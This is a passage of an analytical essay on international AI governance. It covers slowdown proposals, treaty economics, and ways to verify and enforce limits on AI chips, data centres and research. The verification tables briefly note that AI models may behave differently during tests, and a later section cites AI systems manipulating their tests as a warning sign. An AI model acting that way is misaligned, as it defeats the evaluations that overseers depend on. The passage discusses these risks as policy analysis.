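By early December Amodei had published a second essay, which mainly proposed legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) groups the proposals into five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. Mowshowitz also discusses Anthropic's voluntary action and OpenAI's wish to pace. Six months after Anthropic's first post, the companies had moved from asking for the option of a slowdown to calling one necessary, but they still wanted a law that would bind their competitors too.

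Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, but each company says it would slow down if the others did, which would make it an assurance game. These statements don't settle which it is, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down and could say the same at little risk. It would be stronger evidence if a company accepted a burdensome limit before its rivals did, or let outsiders examine its unreleased models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company has a reason to let outsiders in early, because revealing its progress makes it safer for others to slow down.

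### Would a slowdown serve the leading companies?

Companies that call for limits on their own industry invite suspicion. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A large company can absorb a licence that costs millions of dollars in tests and paperwork, but a small one may go out of business. A ban on releasing downloadable models would remove some of the leading companies' cheapest competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators, but says it has argued for regulation anyway because it takes the risks seriously.

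His sincerity matters less than it seems. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, but they still want a safe pace when the hazard is high enough, because a disaster would end their profits too. A proposal can therefore serve a company's interests and still be right about the danger. A company may also exaggerate the danger to win protection, and its enthusiasm for the rules doesn't show whether it is doing so.

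The details of the rules are more informative. In the same model, a leader that chooses to slow down gives up its lead, because the company behind it races to catch up. A law that limited only the most advanced systems would have a similar effect. It would mostly restrict incumbents, since smaller companies could advance freely until they reached the limit. Critics would have much better grounds to suspect a law that put the same heavy requirements on every developer or froze the companies in their current order. The speed limit on AI that improves itself would mainly restrict the leading laboratories, while audits and risk assessments could favour them unless lawmakers exempted smaller firms.

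## Does every country have to agree?

A law that slowed every American AI laboratory would leave more than 190 other countries free to carry on. Whether that matters depends on the danger. One country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but a deadly germ that escaped in one country could spread to the others despite their precautions.

### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

Protection from extinction is what economists call a public good, meaning that everyone can enjoy it whether or not they helped to pay for it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that people's efforts to produce such a good can combine in different ways. Often they add up. Under a "best-shot" rule only the largest effort counts, and under a "weakest-link" rule only the smallest does, as when each person looks after one link of a chain.

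In *Why Cooperate?*, reviewed by Anomaly (2009), the economist Scott Barrett sorts the world's shared problems in much the same way. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives an example of each kind. If astronomers learned that a massive asteroid would hit the Earth in 25 years, a single country would have so much to gain from deflecting the asteroid that it would pay for the whole mission if it had to. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. No country can do it alone, but the rest can make progress without a country as small as Monaco. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the virus could spread again from any country that still had it. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, people might still be catching smallpox.

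Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls short by less in weakest-link problems than in problems where efforts add up, even though weakest-link problems sound like the hardest to solve. A country that neglects its part in a weakest-link problem spoils the result for itself too, so it has a reason to do its share if everyone else does. Voluntary effort falls furthest short under the best-shot rule, where everyone can hope that someone else will act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this pattern in experiments.

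That is reassuring only if every country can do its part. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) recounts that some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help, and that raising the money was difficult even though the benefits were more than 400 times the cost. Somalia's government was able to assist in 1977 but fell in 1991, and Resources suggests that a similar campaign would probably have failed after that. *Global Disease Eradication*, also by Barrett, concludes that eradicating a disease generally takes strong international institutions.

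Weakest-link problems also require every country to be extremely reliable. Suppose that avoiding a catastrophe requires all 193 members of the United Nations to keep a rule, and that each has a 99% chance of keeping it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is 0.99<sup>193</sup>, or about 14%. If each were 99.9% reliable, the chance would be about 82%. If that were the chance for a single decade, the chance of a century without a breach would be only about 15%.

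In reality, most of the doubt about compliance would probably concern a few countries. If 189 states were certain to comply and the other four each had a 52% chance, the average would still be 99%, but the chance that all 193 complied would be only about 7%. But the other countries would know where to send help, and raising those four states to 99% each would lift the chance of full compliance to about 96%. Anomaly sees such weakest-link problems as a reason for every country to care about the stability of every other.

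More than one of these rules can apply to the same danger. A single country could invent a vaccine against an engineered germ and share it with everyone, but keeping the germ from escaping would depend on the least careful laboratory. A nuclear war between great powers depends on a few governments, and most other countries could neither start nor stop it.

### One optimist among many

A country can also cause a disaster while trying to do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of 20 advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. The world's average temperature drops by almost 1°C. The paper calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse". When any member of a group can act alone,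 the member most optimistic about an action decides for everyone.

In their model, each of *N* agents wants to act only if acting would do good. Each agent estimates the value of acting, and its estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. When the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. At least one agent then acts about half the time if there are four agents, and 97% of the time if there are 20.

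The arithmetic is the same as for the 193 states, except that these failures are honest mistakes, so better motives would not prevent them. Governments read much of the same science and talk to one another, so their errors are not independent and the true odds are probably less extreme. But discussion may not end the disagreement. National laws do not solve the problem either, because the country with the highest opinion of the idea is also the most likely to permit it.

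Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone in this position become less willing to act alone, for instance by holding a vote among all who could act and accepting the result. If a vote is impossible, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, an agent that is the only one able to act should do so whenever its estimate is above 0, but if three others have the same power, it should wait for an estimate of at least 1. They concede that mavericks have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. But the case for deferring to others is much stronger when a mistake could cause extinction, because people can usually recover from a mistaken leak.

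The curse also works in reverse when a decision needs everyone's agreement, because the most pessimistic member can block something good. Suppose the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each with a veto, are voting on a resolution whose true value is +1. If they made the same kind of independent errors, at least one would veto it 58% of the time, even if all five cared only about the common good. Requiring every country to agree to a ban can therefore make the ban too unlikely, even though harmful acts are too likely when each country decides for itself.

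### Why consent is hard to get

International law mostly works by unanimous consent, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Guzman (2012) argues in *Against Consent* that this requirement rules out many changes that would leave the world better off. Suppose cleaner factories would cost one country 10 and bring benefits worth 4 to that country and 9 to its downwind neighbour. Together they would gain 3, but the polluter would lose 6, so it refuses. The neighbour could persuade the polluter to agree by paying it between 6 and 9.

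Such bargains become much harder to strike as more countries take part. Twenty-three states negotiated the original world trade agreement after the Second World War. Its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), had 153 members when Guzman wrote, and they had been negotiating a new agreement since 2001 without success.

Some governments hold out because they expect others to pay for their signature. If a treaty needs all ten countries in a region, any of them can threaten to block it. If the treaty would bring them a total gain of 30 but each demands 5 for signing, the demands add up to 50 and there is no deal. Negotiators often get everyone to agree only by making the text weaker or vaguer. Even then, governments may have to ratify the treaty at home before it binds them. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators are enough to block a treaty, and the country signed but never ratified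 the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

Guzman would keep a role for consent. States may be more willing to obey rules they accepted, and a right to refuse protects them from rules that would harm them. But consent does not guarantee compliance. Developing countries accepted strict rules on patents and copyright because WTO membership required it, and getting them to comply has been a major problem. Guzman would give more weight to standards that international bodies can issue without every state's agreement, and observes that the European Union moved towards majority voting as it grew.

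Governments have already found ways to act without every country's consent. *The Decay of Consent* (2014) examined competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. International law in these areas still largely required consent, but governments were increasingly using informal arrangements and unilateral action instead, often in ways that gave some states clearly more power than others.

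Majority voting works only if the losers obey. Members of the European Union usually do, because they would lose a great deal by leaving. A nuclear-armed state that lost a vote about its own weapons could ignore the result. The Security Council can impose obligations on states that have not agreed to them, but any permanent member can veto action against itself, and the Council has no army of its own. Dropping the requirement for consent would therefore help least with the states that have the most dangerous weapons.

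### Why voluntary treaties stay small

Even if talks were easy and every member of a treaty kept its word, most countries might still choose not to join. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains this with a model of self-enforcing agreements, which hold without any authority above them because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In a model of 190 identical countries, each can act on a shared problem or do nothing. Acting costs a country 2.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. Acting therefore leaves a country 1.5 worse off, whatever the others do, so without a treaty none acts. Countries that sign a treaty choose together what is best for their group, while each of the others chooses what is best for itself.

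| Countries that act | Gain to each that acts | Gain to each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 190 | 187.5 | – |

A treaty between two countries would achieve nothing, because both would lose by acting. In a treaty of three, each member gains 0.5. If one member left, the other two would stop acting and the one that left would get nothing, so all three stay. A fourth country would get 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 3 from the efforts of the other three, so it stays out. The treaty ends up with three members and 187 free riders, who do better than the members. Together, the 190 countries gain 562.5, less than 2% of the 35,625 they would gain if everyone acted.

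In general, the number of treaty members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) note in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that if this ratio is 2.5, the treaty would have three members no matter how many countries there were.

All 190 countries could sign a treaty under which everyone stopped acting if anyone left, but nobody would believe the threat. If one country left, the other 189 would each have to give up a gain of 186.5 to punish it, and they would rather carry on without it. Threatening to end cooperation for good has the same problem, although in theory it can restrain rivals who meet repeatedly. Barrett points out that governments can always renegotiate, and that they would all prefer a fresh start to endless punishment.

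If acting cost 189.5 instead of 2.5, all 190 countries would join, because the treaty would not be worthwhile unless they all did. But each would gain only 0.5. In this model, countries can sustain worldwide cooperation only when they have little to gain from it.

Karp and Simon (2012) caution in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that economists concluded coalitions would be small from particular numerical examples. Real countries also differ enormously in size. More importantly for extinction, each country's effort in Barrett's model adds a little to everyone's welfare, but a catastrophe may happen all at once if too few countries act.

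In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) finds that treaties can help countries avoid a catastrophe if they know exactly where the threshold that triggers it lies and have a great deal to gain from avoiding it. Suppose a catastrophe will cost every country 100 unless at least 150 countries act, and acting costs each of them 2.5. If exactly 150 countries are acting, none will drop out, because a country that did would lose 100 to save 2.5.

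If the threshold were equally likely to be any number from 101 to 180, one country's withdrawal would raise the risk by at most 1 in 80. The expected loss from withdrawing would then be at most 1.25, less than a country loses by acting, so each country would do better to drop out. But if the catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, the expected loss would be up to 12.5, and the 150 countries would keep acting. Governments that think extinction would be bad enough may therefore do their part without knowing whether it will be decisive, as long as they expect enough others to do theirs.

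### How the Montreal Protocol got everyone to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty that began with a minority of states and ended with all of them. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries moved to cut CFCs in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified the treaty. Developed countries had phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world had by 2010.

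Barrett explains that the benefits of banning CFCs so outweighed the cost for industrial countries that each would have wanted a ban even if no other country acted. The difficulty was persuading poorer countries to join and stopping factories from moving to countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol's members therefore helped poorer countries with the cost and banned trade in CFCs with non-members.

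With trade restrictions, a country loses more by staying out as more countries join. In the earlier example, each of the 190 countries loses 1.5 on balance by acting. Suppose members also refuse to trade certain goods with non-members, and both countries lose 0.05 for each trading relationship that ends. An early member would lose trade in those goods with most of the world. But once 110 other countries have joined, a country that stays out loses 5.5 in trade, while one that joins loses 3.95 in trade with the remaining non-members and 1.5 from acting, a total of 5.45. From then on, every remaining country does better by joining, and once all have joined, no country loses any trade.

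A treaty can get past the early stage by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute part of the Montreal Protocol's success to such a rule. They think an agreement on oil pollution at sea spread in a similar way, because coastal countries could close their ports to tankers that did not meet the new standard.

They are more cautious about broader trade penalties, such as tariffs on countries that do too little about climate change, because the targets may retaliate. They tested the idea in laboratory games where players could make free trade conditional on contributing to a public good. When one player could impose this condition on everyone, groups tried it more often but were less likely to coordinate successfully. Groups tried it less often but did better overall when the condition needed enough votes to pass the tipping point.

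Trade penalties must also be large compared with the cost of joining. In the example above, if each lost trading relationship cost less than about 0.008, even the last country outside the treaty would prefer to stay out. Anomaly objects that Barrett's account does not fully explain why governments wrote such different treaties for ozone and climate change. CFCs had cheap and effective substitutes, while replacing fossil fuels would have cost far more. The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of only 38 wealthy countries and did not penalize countries that stayed out.

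A government that sees a new weapon or superintelligence as essential to its survival is unlikely to accept a substitute or to give it up for the sake of trade. Trade threats would have little effect on a country that hardly trades, and a boycott of a very large economy would hurt the countries that imposed it. Protecting the ozone layer also left more room for violations than containing a deadly germ does, because the result depended on countries' combined efforts and a little smuggling did little harm.

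### Controlling a bottleneck

A treaty among three countries would do almost nothing about climate change, but it could be enough to control a technology if those countries made something essential to it. Uranium enrichment and advanced AI chips both depend on scarce equipment, so suppliers can set conditions for everyone else. The draft agreement on superintelligence would do this by denying chips to non-members. A country that refused to sign would do little harm as long as it could not build the technology on its own. If each party independently had a 99% chance of keeping a ban, there would be a 95% chance that five suppliers all kept it, but only a 14% chance that 193 states all did.

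A small group of countries can sometimes bring in the rest without denying them anything. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that climate negotiations have a "tipping set", a group of countries that could induce all the others to act by acting first. This works only if acting becomes more attractive as more countries do it, as when they adopt a common technical standard. Abandoning a weapon that gives its owner an advantage over everyone else may instead become less attractive as more countries do it, because any country that still has the weapon gains more by keeping it.

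A bottleneck does not restrain the countries that control it, so these suppliers still need an agreement among themselves. Each supplier gives up sales under such an agreement, and any supplier that breaks it can win the others' customers. The countries they cut off also have a strong reason to develop their own supply.

Chip controls weaken as AI algorithms become more efficient. If their efficiency keeps tripling each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a country that had smuggled in only 1% of the chips it needed would have enough in a little over four years without getting more.

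A weapon like Bostrom's easy nukes would have no bottleneck. Trade penalties might still persuade governments to ban it, but a failed state could not enforce the ban. A coalition would then have to help, replace or fight any government that could not or would not police its own people.

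## Could cheating be detected and stopped?

Countries that controlled a bottleneck would still need to know whether their partners were keeping the rules. Inspectors could check, but governments seldom agree to let them go wherever they like. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why even a government with nothing to hide might refuse. Inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat may also learn where a country is weak, and their own government could use that knowledge in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection deters cheating without leaving the inspected country too exposed.

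### The trade-off between transparency and security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can secretly arm, and a second can watch it, attack it or build up its own forces. As an invented example that ignores the model's discount on future gains, suppose peace is worth 100 to the two states together. A war now would give the watching state 70 and its rival 20, and destroy the other 10. If the rival managed to arm first, it would get 80. Each attempt to arm reduces its payoff by 1 and has a 10% chance of success.

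The rival can expect an attempt to get the new weapon to bring it 5 more than the 20 it would get in a war (10% of 60, minus the cost of 1). The watching state can offer at most 10 as a reward for restraint, because a war would destroy only 10. The rival loses this reward if inspectors catch it, or if it succeeds and everyone learns of the weapon. It therefore no longer benefits from cheating once the chance of losing the reward reaches 50%. Successful attempts account for 10 percentage points of that chance, so inspectors must catch about 44% of failed attempts.

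Inspections can also reveal too much. The rival can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth about 25 to it, so an agreement can leave the watching state no more than 75. If the inspectors learn enough to make an attack worth more than 75 to the watching state, no division of the 100 satisfies both sides. The two states need inspections that catch 44% of attempts but add no more than 5 to the value of attacking.

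A state needs closer watching when it can arm quickly or when a small violation would matter a lot. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to check than a total ban, because one secret bomb changes little when a rival has a hundred. Germs that could cause human extinction would need a total ban, because no number of them is safe, and this makes compliance harder to check.

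The model also implies that the two states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting the weapon and however little they trusted each other. The watching state would see any violation at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement.

### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons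 that Iraq no longer had.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Checking aircraft would have meant inspecting civilian factories and military stores. Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed how low its stores were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

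The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in 1972, after satellites had become better at counting silos. Shorter-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to see. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty that eliminated these missiles allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

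Besides the change in satellites, military missiles and civilian space rockets came to look less alike between 1964 and 1972. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in the 1980s largely because its leaders decided that the army had been hiding waste and incompetence more than vital secrets. The trade-off therefore depends partly on what governments believe an enemy could learn, and they can be wrong about that.

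### What outsiders can see

In *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Canadian AI researcher Mark Daley places AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology in how easily they can be monitored. Satellites can watch silos, but in biotechnology the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. A data centre is large and uses a great deal of power, but its outside doesn't show what the chips are computing.

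| What governments might limit | What outsiders can observe | What inspectors might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Satellites can count them | Little, because nobody has to go inside |
| Uranium enrichment plants | The plants are large and few, but the same machines make reactor fuel and bomb fuel | Mainly nuclear secrets, because the plants stand apart from other forces |
| Biological laboratories | Very little, because weapons work resembles medicine | Trade secrets from a whole industry |
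| AI data centres | Buildings, power use and deliveries of chips | AI models, trade secrets, and intelligence or military work |
| Research by a few people | Almost nothing | Private notes, conversations and code |

The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the ban on such weapons. For AI, the last two rows of the table require very different kinds of checking.

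### Checking data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that known chips are doing what their owners declare, and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips. The report describes six methods, each of which could eventually provide evidence on its own.

| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss | What it still needed in 2025 |
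|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from the owner's declaration | Activity on chips with a secret back door | Secure designs, and possibly new chips |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Work disguised to look permitted | Suitable taps, and software to interpret the traffic |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Fake records designed to pass a partial check | Sensors, sealed enclosures and better tests |
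| Whistleblowers | Anything an insider knows about | Projects with small, loyal teams | Little new technology |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that do not match | People who lie well | Little new technology |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and messages | Well-concealed projects | Little new technology, but other states may not trust the evidence |

The sensors would be part of an accounting system in which the owner records every job the chips perform. Inspectors would rerun parts of a sample of these jobs on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. Power meters would help them estimate how much computing the chips did in total. If the declared jobs accounted for nearly all of it, too little would remain for a secret training run. Nobody has yet built computers for these checks that the American and Chinese governments would both trust with their most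 valuable AI.

A cruder method might reveal less to inspectors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest putting chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group but very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. Better methods for training across distant sites would weaken this safeguard.

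Undeclared chips are harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart think following chips from the factory is more reliable than searching the world for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. A register, cameras and visits would need no new technology. But millions of chips have already left the factories without a central record, and inspectors would have to find those first.

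Servers around the world could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it signals and timing its replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make a stolen chip seem to be in its proper place. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure new chips would take at least two years to develop. A sealed device that fits beside an existing chip might take one or two years to develop, plus another year to manufacture and install.

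All these methods have to protect secrets as well as detect cheating. An independent inspector could help by seeing everything but reporting only whether a country has complied. The research group METR had extensive access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might have helped other developers. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. A rival government might refuse to rely on an inspector in this way, especially if it remembered the CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq.

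*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better technology doesn't necessarily ease the problem, because the same information can help both inspectors and military planners. For example, Daley says an AI might use records of power use and chip failures to work out a laboratory's schedule or how quickly a country could mobilize its computers. A government also has to worry about what future AI could extract from records it hands over today, so it may provide less. Its rival then has more doubts and more reason to demand access. Daley proposes building systems that reveal only whether a country has complied, and letting that country check what the systems collect. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory did something similar, but what it had to check was much simpler.

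### Checking research

A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. The draft agreement on superintelligence would let people keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them, so a group could do much of this research on computers it was allowed to own.

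Scher lists 28 possible measures, including some that prevent violations instead of detecting them. The main ones fall into these groups:

| Measures | What they could detect | What they would miss | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying and sting operations | Secret projects and people willing to join them | Small groups that keep silent | Rewards, safe channels and asylum for informants |
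| International search warrants | Notes, code and computers at a suspected site | Sites that nobody suspects | A judge or agency that states accept |
| Resident auditors, software on work computers and review of research plans | Banned work at known laboratories | Work that staff do elsewhere | Permission for outsiders to watch |
| AI that reviews code | Banned methods, without showing people the code | Code that staff withhold or disguise | Proof that all code goes through the review |
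| Tests of AI models | Unexplained gains in ability | Secret models, and models that behave differently in tests | A reliable way to measure the most a model can do |
| Review of training runs | New methods in use on monitored chips | Training on secret chips | A way to confirm what code and data a run used |
| Review of what people ask AI models to do | AI systems doing banned research | Disguised requests and secret chips | Proof that the review covers nearly all chips |
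| Checks on chip designers and factories | Banned improvements in chips | Better algorithms for existing chips | Cooperation from a few companies |

Informants and spies are the best hope of finding a secret project. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes similar rewards for AI. Short-notice inspections have a weaker record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand one at any site in another member's territory, but none ever has.

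Reviewing large training runs could limit the damage from research that inspectors miss. A new method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one, and even a good method needs many chips to produce a powerful AI. A violator who tried to use the method on a monitored cluster would reveal it. This safeguard fails if the violator also has a large secret cluster, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

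Making the research illegal would also deter many people. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Today, laboratories need rare experts, who may reveal a secret project. Once AI can do most AI research, such a project may need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Governments would then lose many potential informants, so a ban would be easier to check if it began before then.

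### Why limits on computing power wear out

Even perfect inspection would not stop better algorithms from weakening a fixed limit on computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold each year. The study combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. It then separated the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation by comparing Llama models that had the same design but used different amounts of computation.

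At that rate, after three years a training run at a fixed limit could produce an AI that would originally have taken 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as much compute. At the draft agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, that would be an AI that originally took about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The estimate is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama models Ho and colleagues used, the yearly improvement could be anywhere from none to fiftyfold. They also assumed that large and small training runs improve at the same rate, which may be wrong. A research ban might slow progress too. If progress fell in proportion to research effort, and the ban cut that effort to a tenth, three years would bring only a 1.7-fold improvement.

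In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s running at full speed could perform that many operations in about four months. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, then after two years fewer than 300 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time. The methods in Baker and colleagues' report are for uses that involve thousands of chips over several months.

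Small errors in accounting would matter more as well. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI by having companies log their computing and move much of it from research to serving customers. They conclude that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 chips, which could perform almost 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year.

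*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's disclosure was very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that the company's strongest models might have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that the most dangerous abilities might still require more. In that case, limits on computing power would still delay the worst systems, but for less time than the limits' designers hoped.

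Governments could limit ability instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on a model's "loss", which measures how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms would not make such a limit obsolete in the same way. But Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect the second stage, when models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Inspectors would also need access to a model to measure its loss, so the limit would not help them find a secret one.

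### What happens after someone is caught?

Catching a violation achieves little if nobody can respond in time. Daley warns that other governments would find out too late if they discovered a forbidden training run only after the developer had copied the finished model. He wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity and penalties that increase in steps.

The mildest penalty is exposure. A government that publishes its evidence may reveal a spy or a method of surveillance, and the next cheat will know what to avoid. Coe and Vaynman add that news of the cheating may make other countries less willing to comply.

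Sanctions do more damage but usually work slowly. They may have helped persuade Iraq to suspend its weapons programmes, though Iraq planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not tell that the programmes had stopped. Refusing to sell chips to a country would come too late if it already had enough for a dangerous project.

Some chips could enforce a rule by shutting down unless an international regulator renewed their licence, so nobody would have to decide to attack. But the power to switch off chips would give the regulator great influence, so Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. The mechanism would not stop a project that used secret chips without it.

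In ordinary arms control, the victim of cheating can threaten to build the forbidden weapon too. The threat is credible because the victim wants to restore the balance. Copying the cheater is a poor response to a project that might kill everyone, since a second project could add to the danger.

This is why both the draft agreement and the proposal to deter superintelligence through sabotage ultimately rely on force. Sabotage may be easier to deny than a missile strike, but the victim can still discover who did it and retaliate. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm a rival. An attack on a data centre that a company has built abroad could also draw the host country into the conflict.

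China, Russia and the United States could respond to an invasion with nuclear weapons, which Iraq could not. Suppose a leader believes that a nuclear-armed rival's AI project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that bombing it would certainly end the project but carry a 20% chance of a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. The expected death toll is then 10% of the people now alive, whether the leader bombs or waits. If the leader is only half sure that the project exists, the expected death toll from bombing is twice that from waiting. Counting future generations could still favor bombing, because the war would leave survivors. A leader who counted them would make a more credible threat, but might also attack on weak evidence.

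The evidence will often be weak. If 5% of inspected states have a secret project, and inspections catch 90% of those but wrongly accuse 5% of innocent states, just over half of all accusations will be false. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, but say that frequent ones make agreements harder to sustain because even honest states may be punished.

Even a successful attack would not stop a rival permanently, because the rival could rebuild. If each strike carried an independent 20% risk of nuclear war, three would carry a 49% risk. Enforcing an agreement this way might still reduce the chance of extinction if superintelligence were dangerous enough, but it could easily cause the great-power war that many advocates of global governance most want to prevent. Force is more useful as a threat that leaders rarely have to carry out, so an agreement needs other penalties that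 they would be willing to use first.

### Could an agreement work without trust?

Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that rivals can manage without perfect verification if the chance of catching a cheat and the penalty are both high enough. She proposes that the two countries leave the normal speed of AI development alone, but agree to slow or pause specified work when warning signs show that danger is outpacing safeguards. These signs could include a sharp rise in the share of AI research done by AI, or more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their tests.

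A simple calculation supports her. If a government would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 30 if caught, cheating loses on average once the chance of detection is above 25%. But if it expects secret superintelligence to bring lasting dominance worth 1,000, that chance has to exceed 97%, and a penalty imposed after it has gained dominance may not hurt it at all. Daley likewise thinks a country that expects a decisive lead would have little reason to accept monitoring. Agreement is more plausible while both governments expect any lead to be temporary.

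They could begin by telling each other about large training runs without limiting the runs themselves. Each would then have less reason to fear a surprise, although both could go on building increasingly dangerous systems. Wagman's brakes would offer more protection but require more access to companies, where many of the warning signs would appear.

So far, the US and Chinese governments have promised more than they can check. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Researchers from both countries were working on verification that month. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that it could widen the range of risks on which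 the two countries can cooperate.

Technical work can reduce uncertainty about whether cheating would be detected, but governments still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley stresses that neither number came from the science. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. An international group of scientists later spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the system that monitors the 1996 test ban. Daley wants American and Chinese experts to start similar joint tests for AI before their governments negotiate, and to work in much shorter cycles because AI is developing too quickly for a twenty-year process.

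## What does the record of controlling dangerous technologies show?

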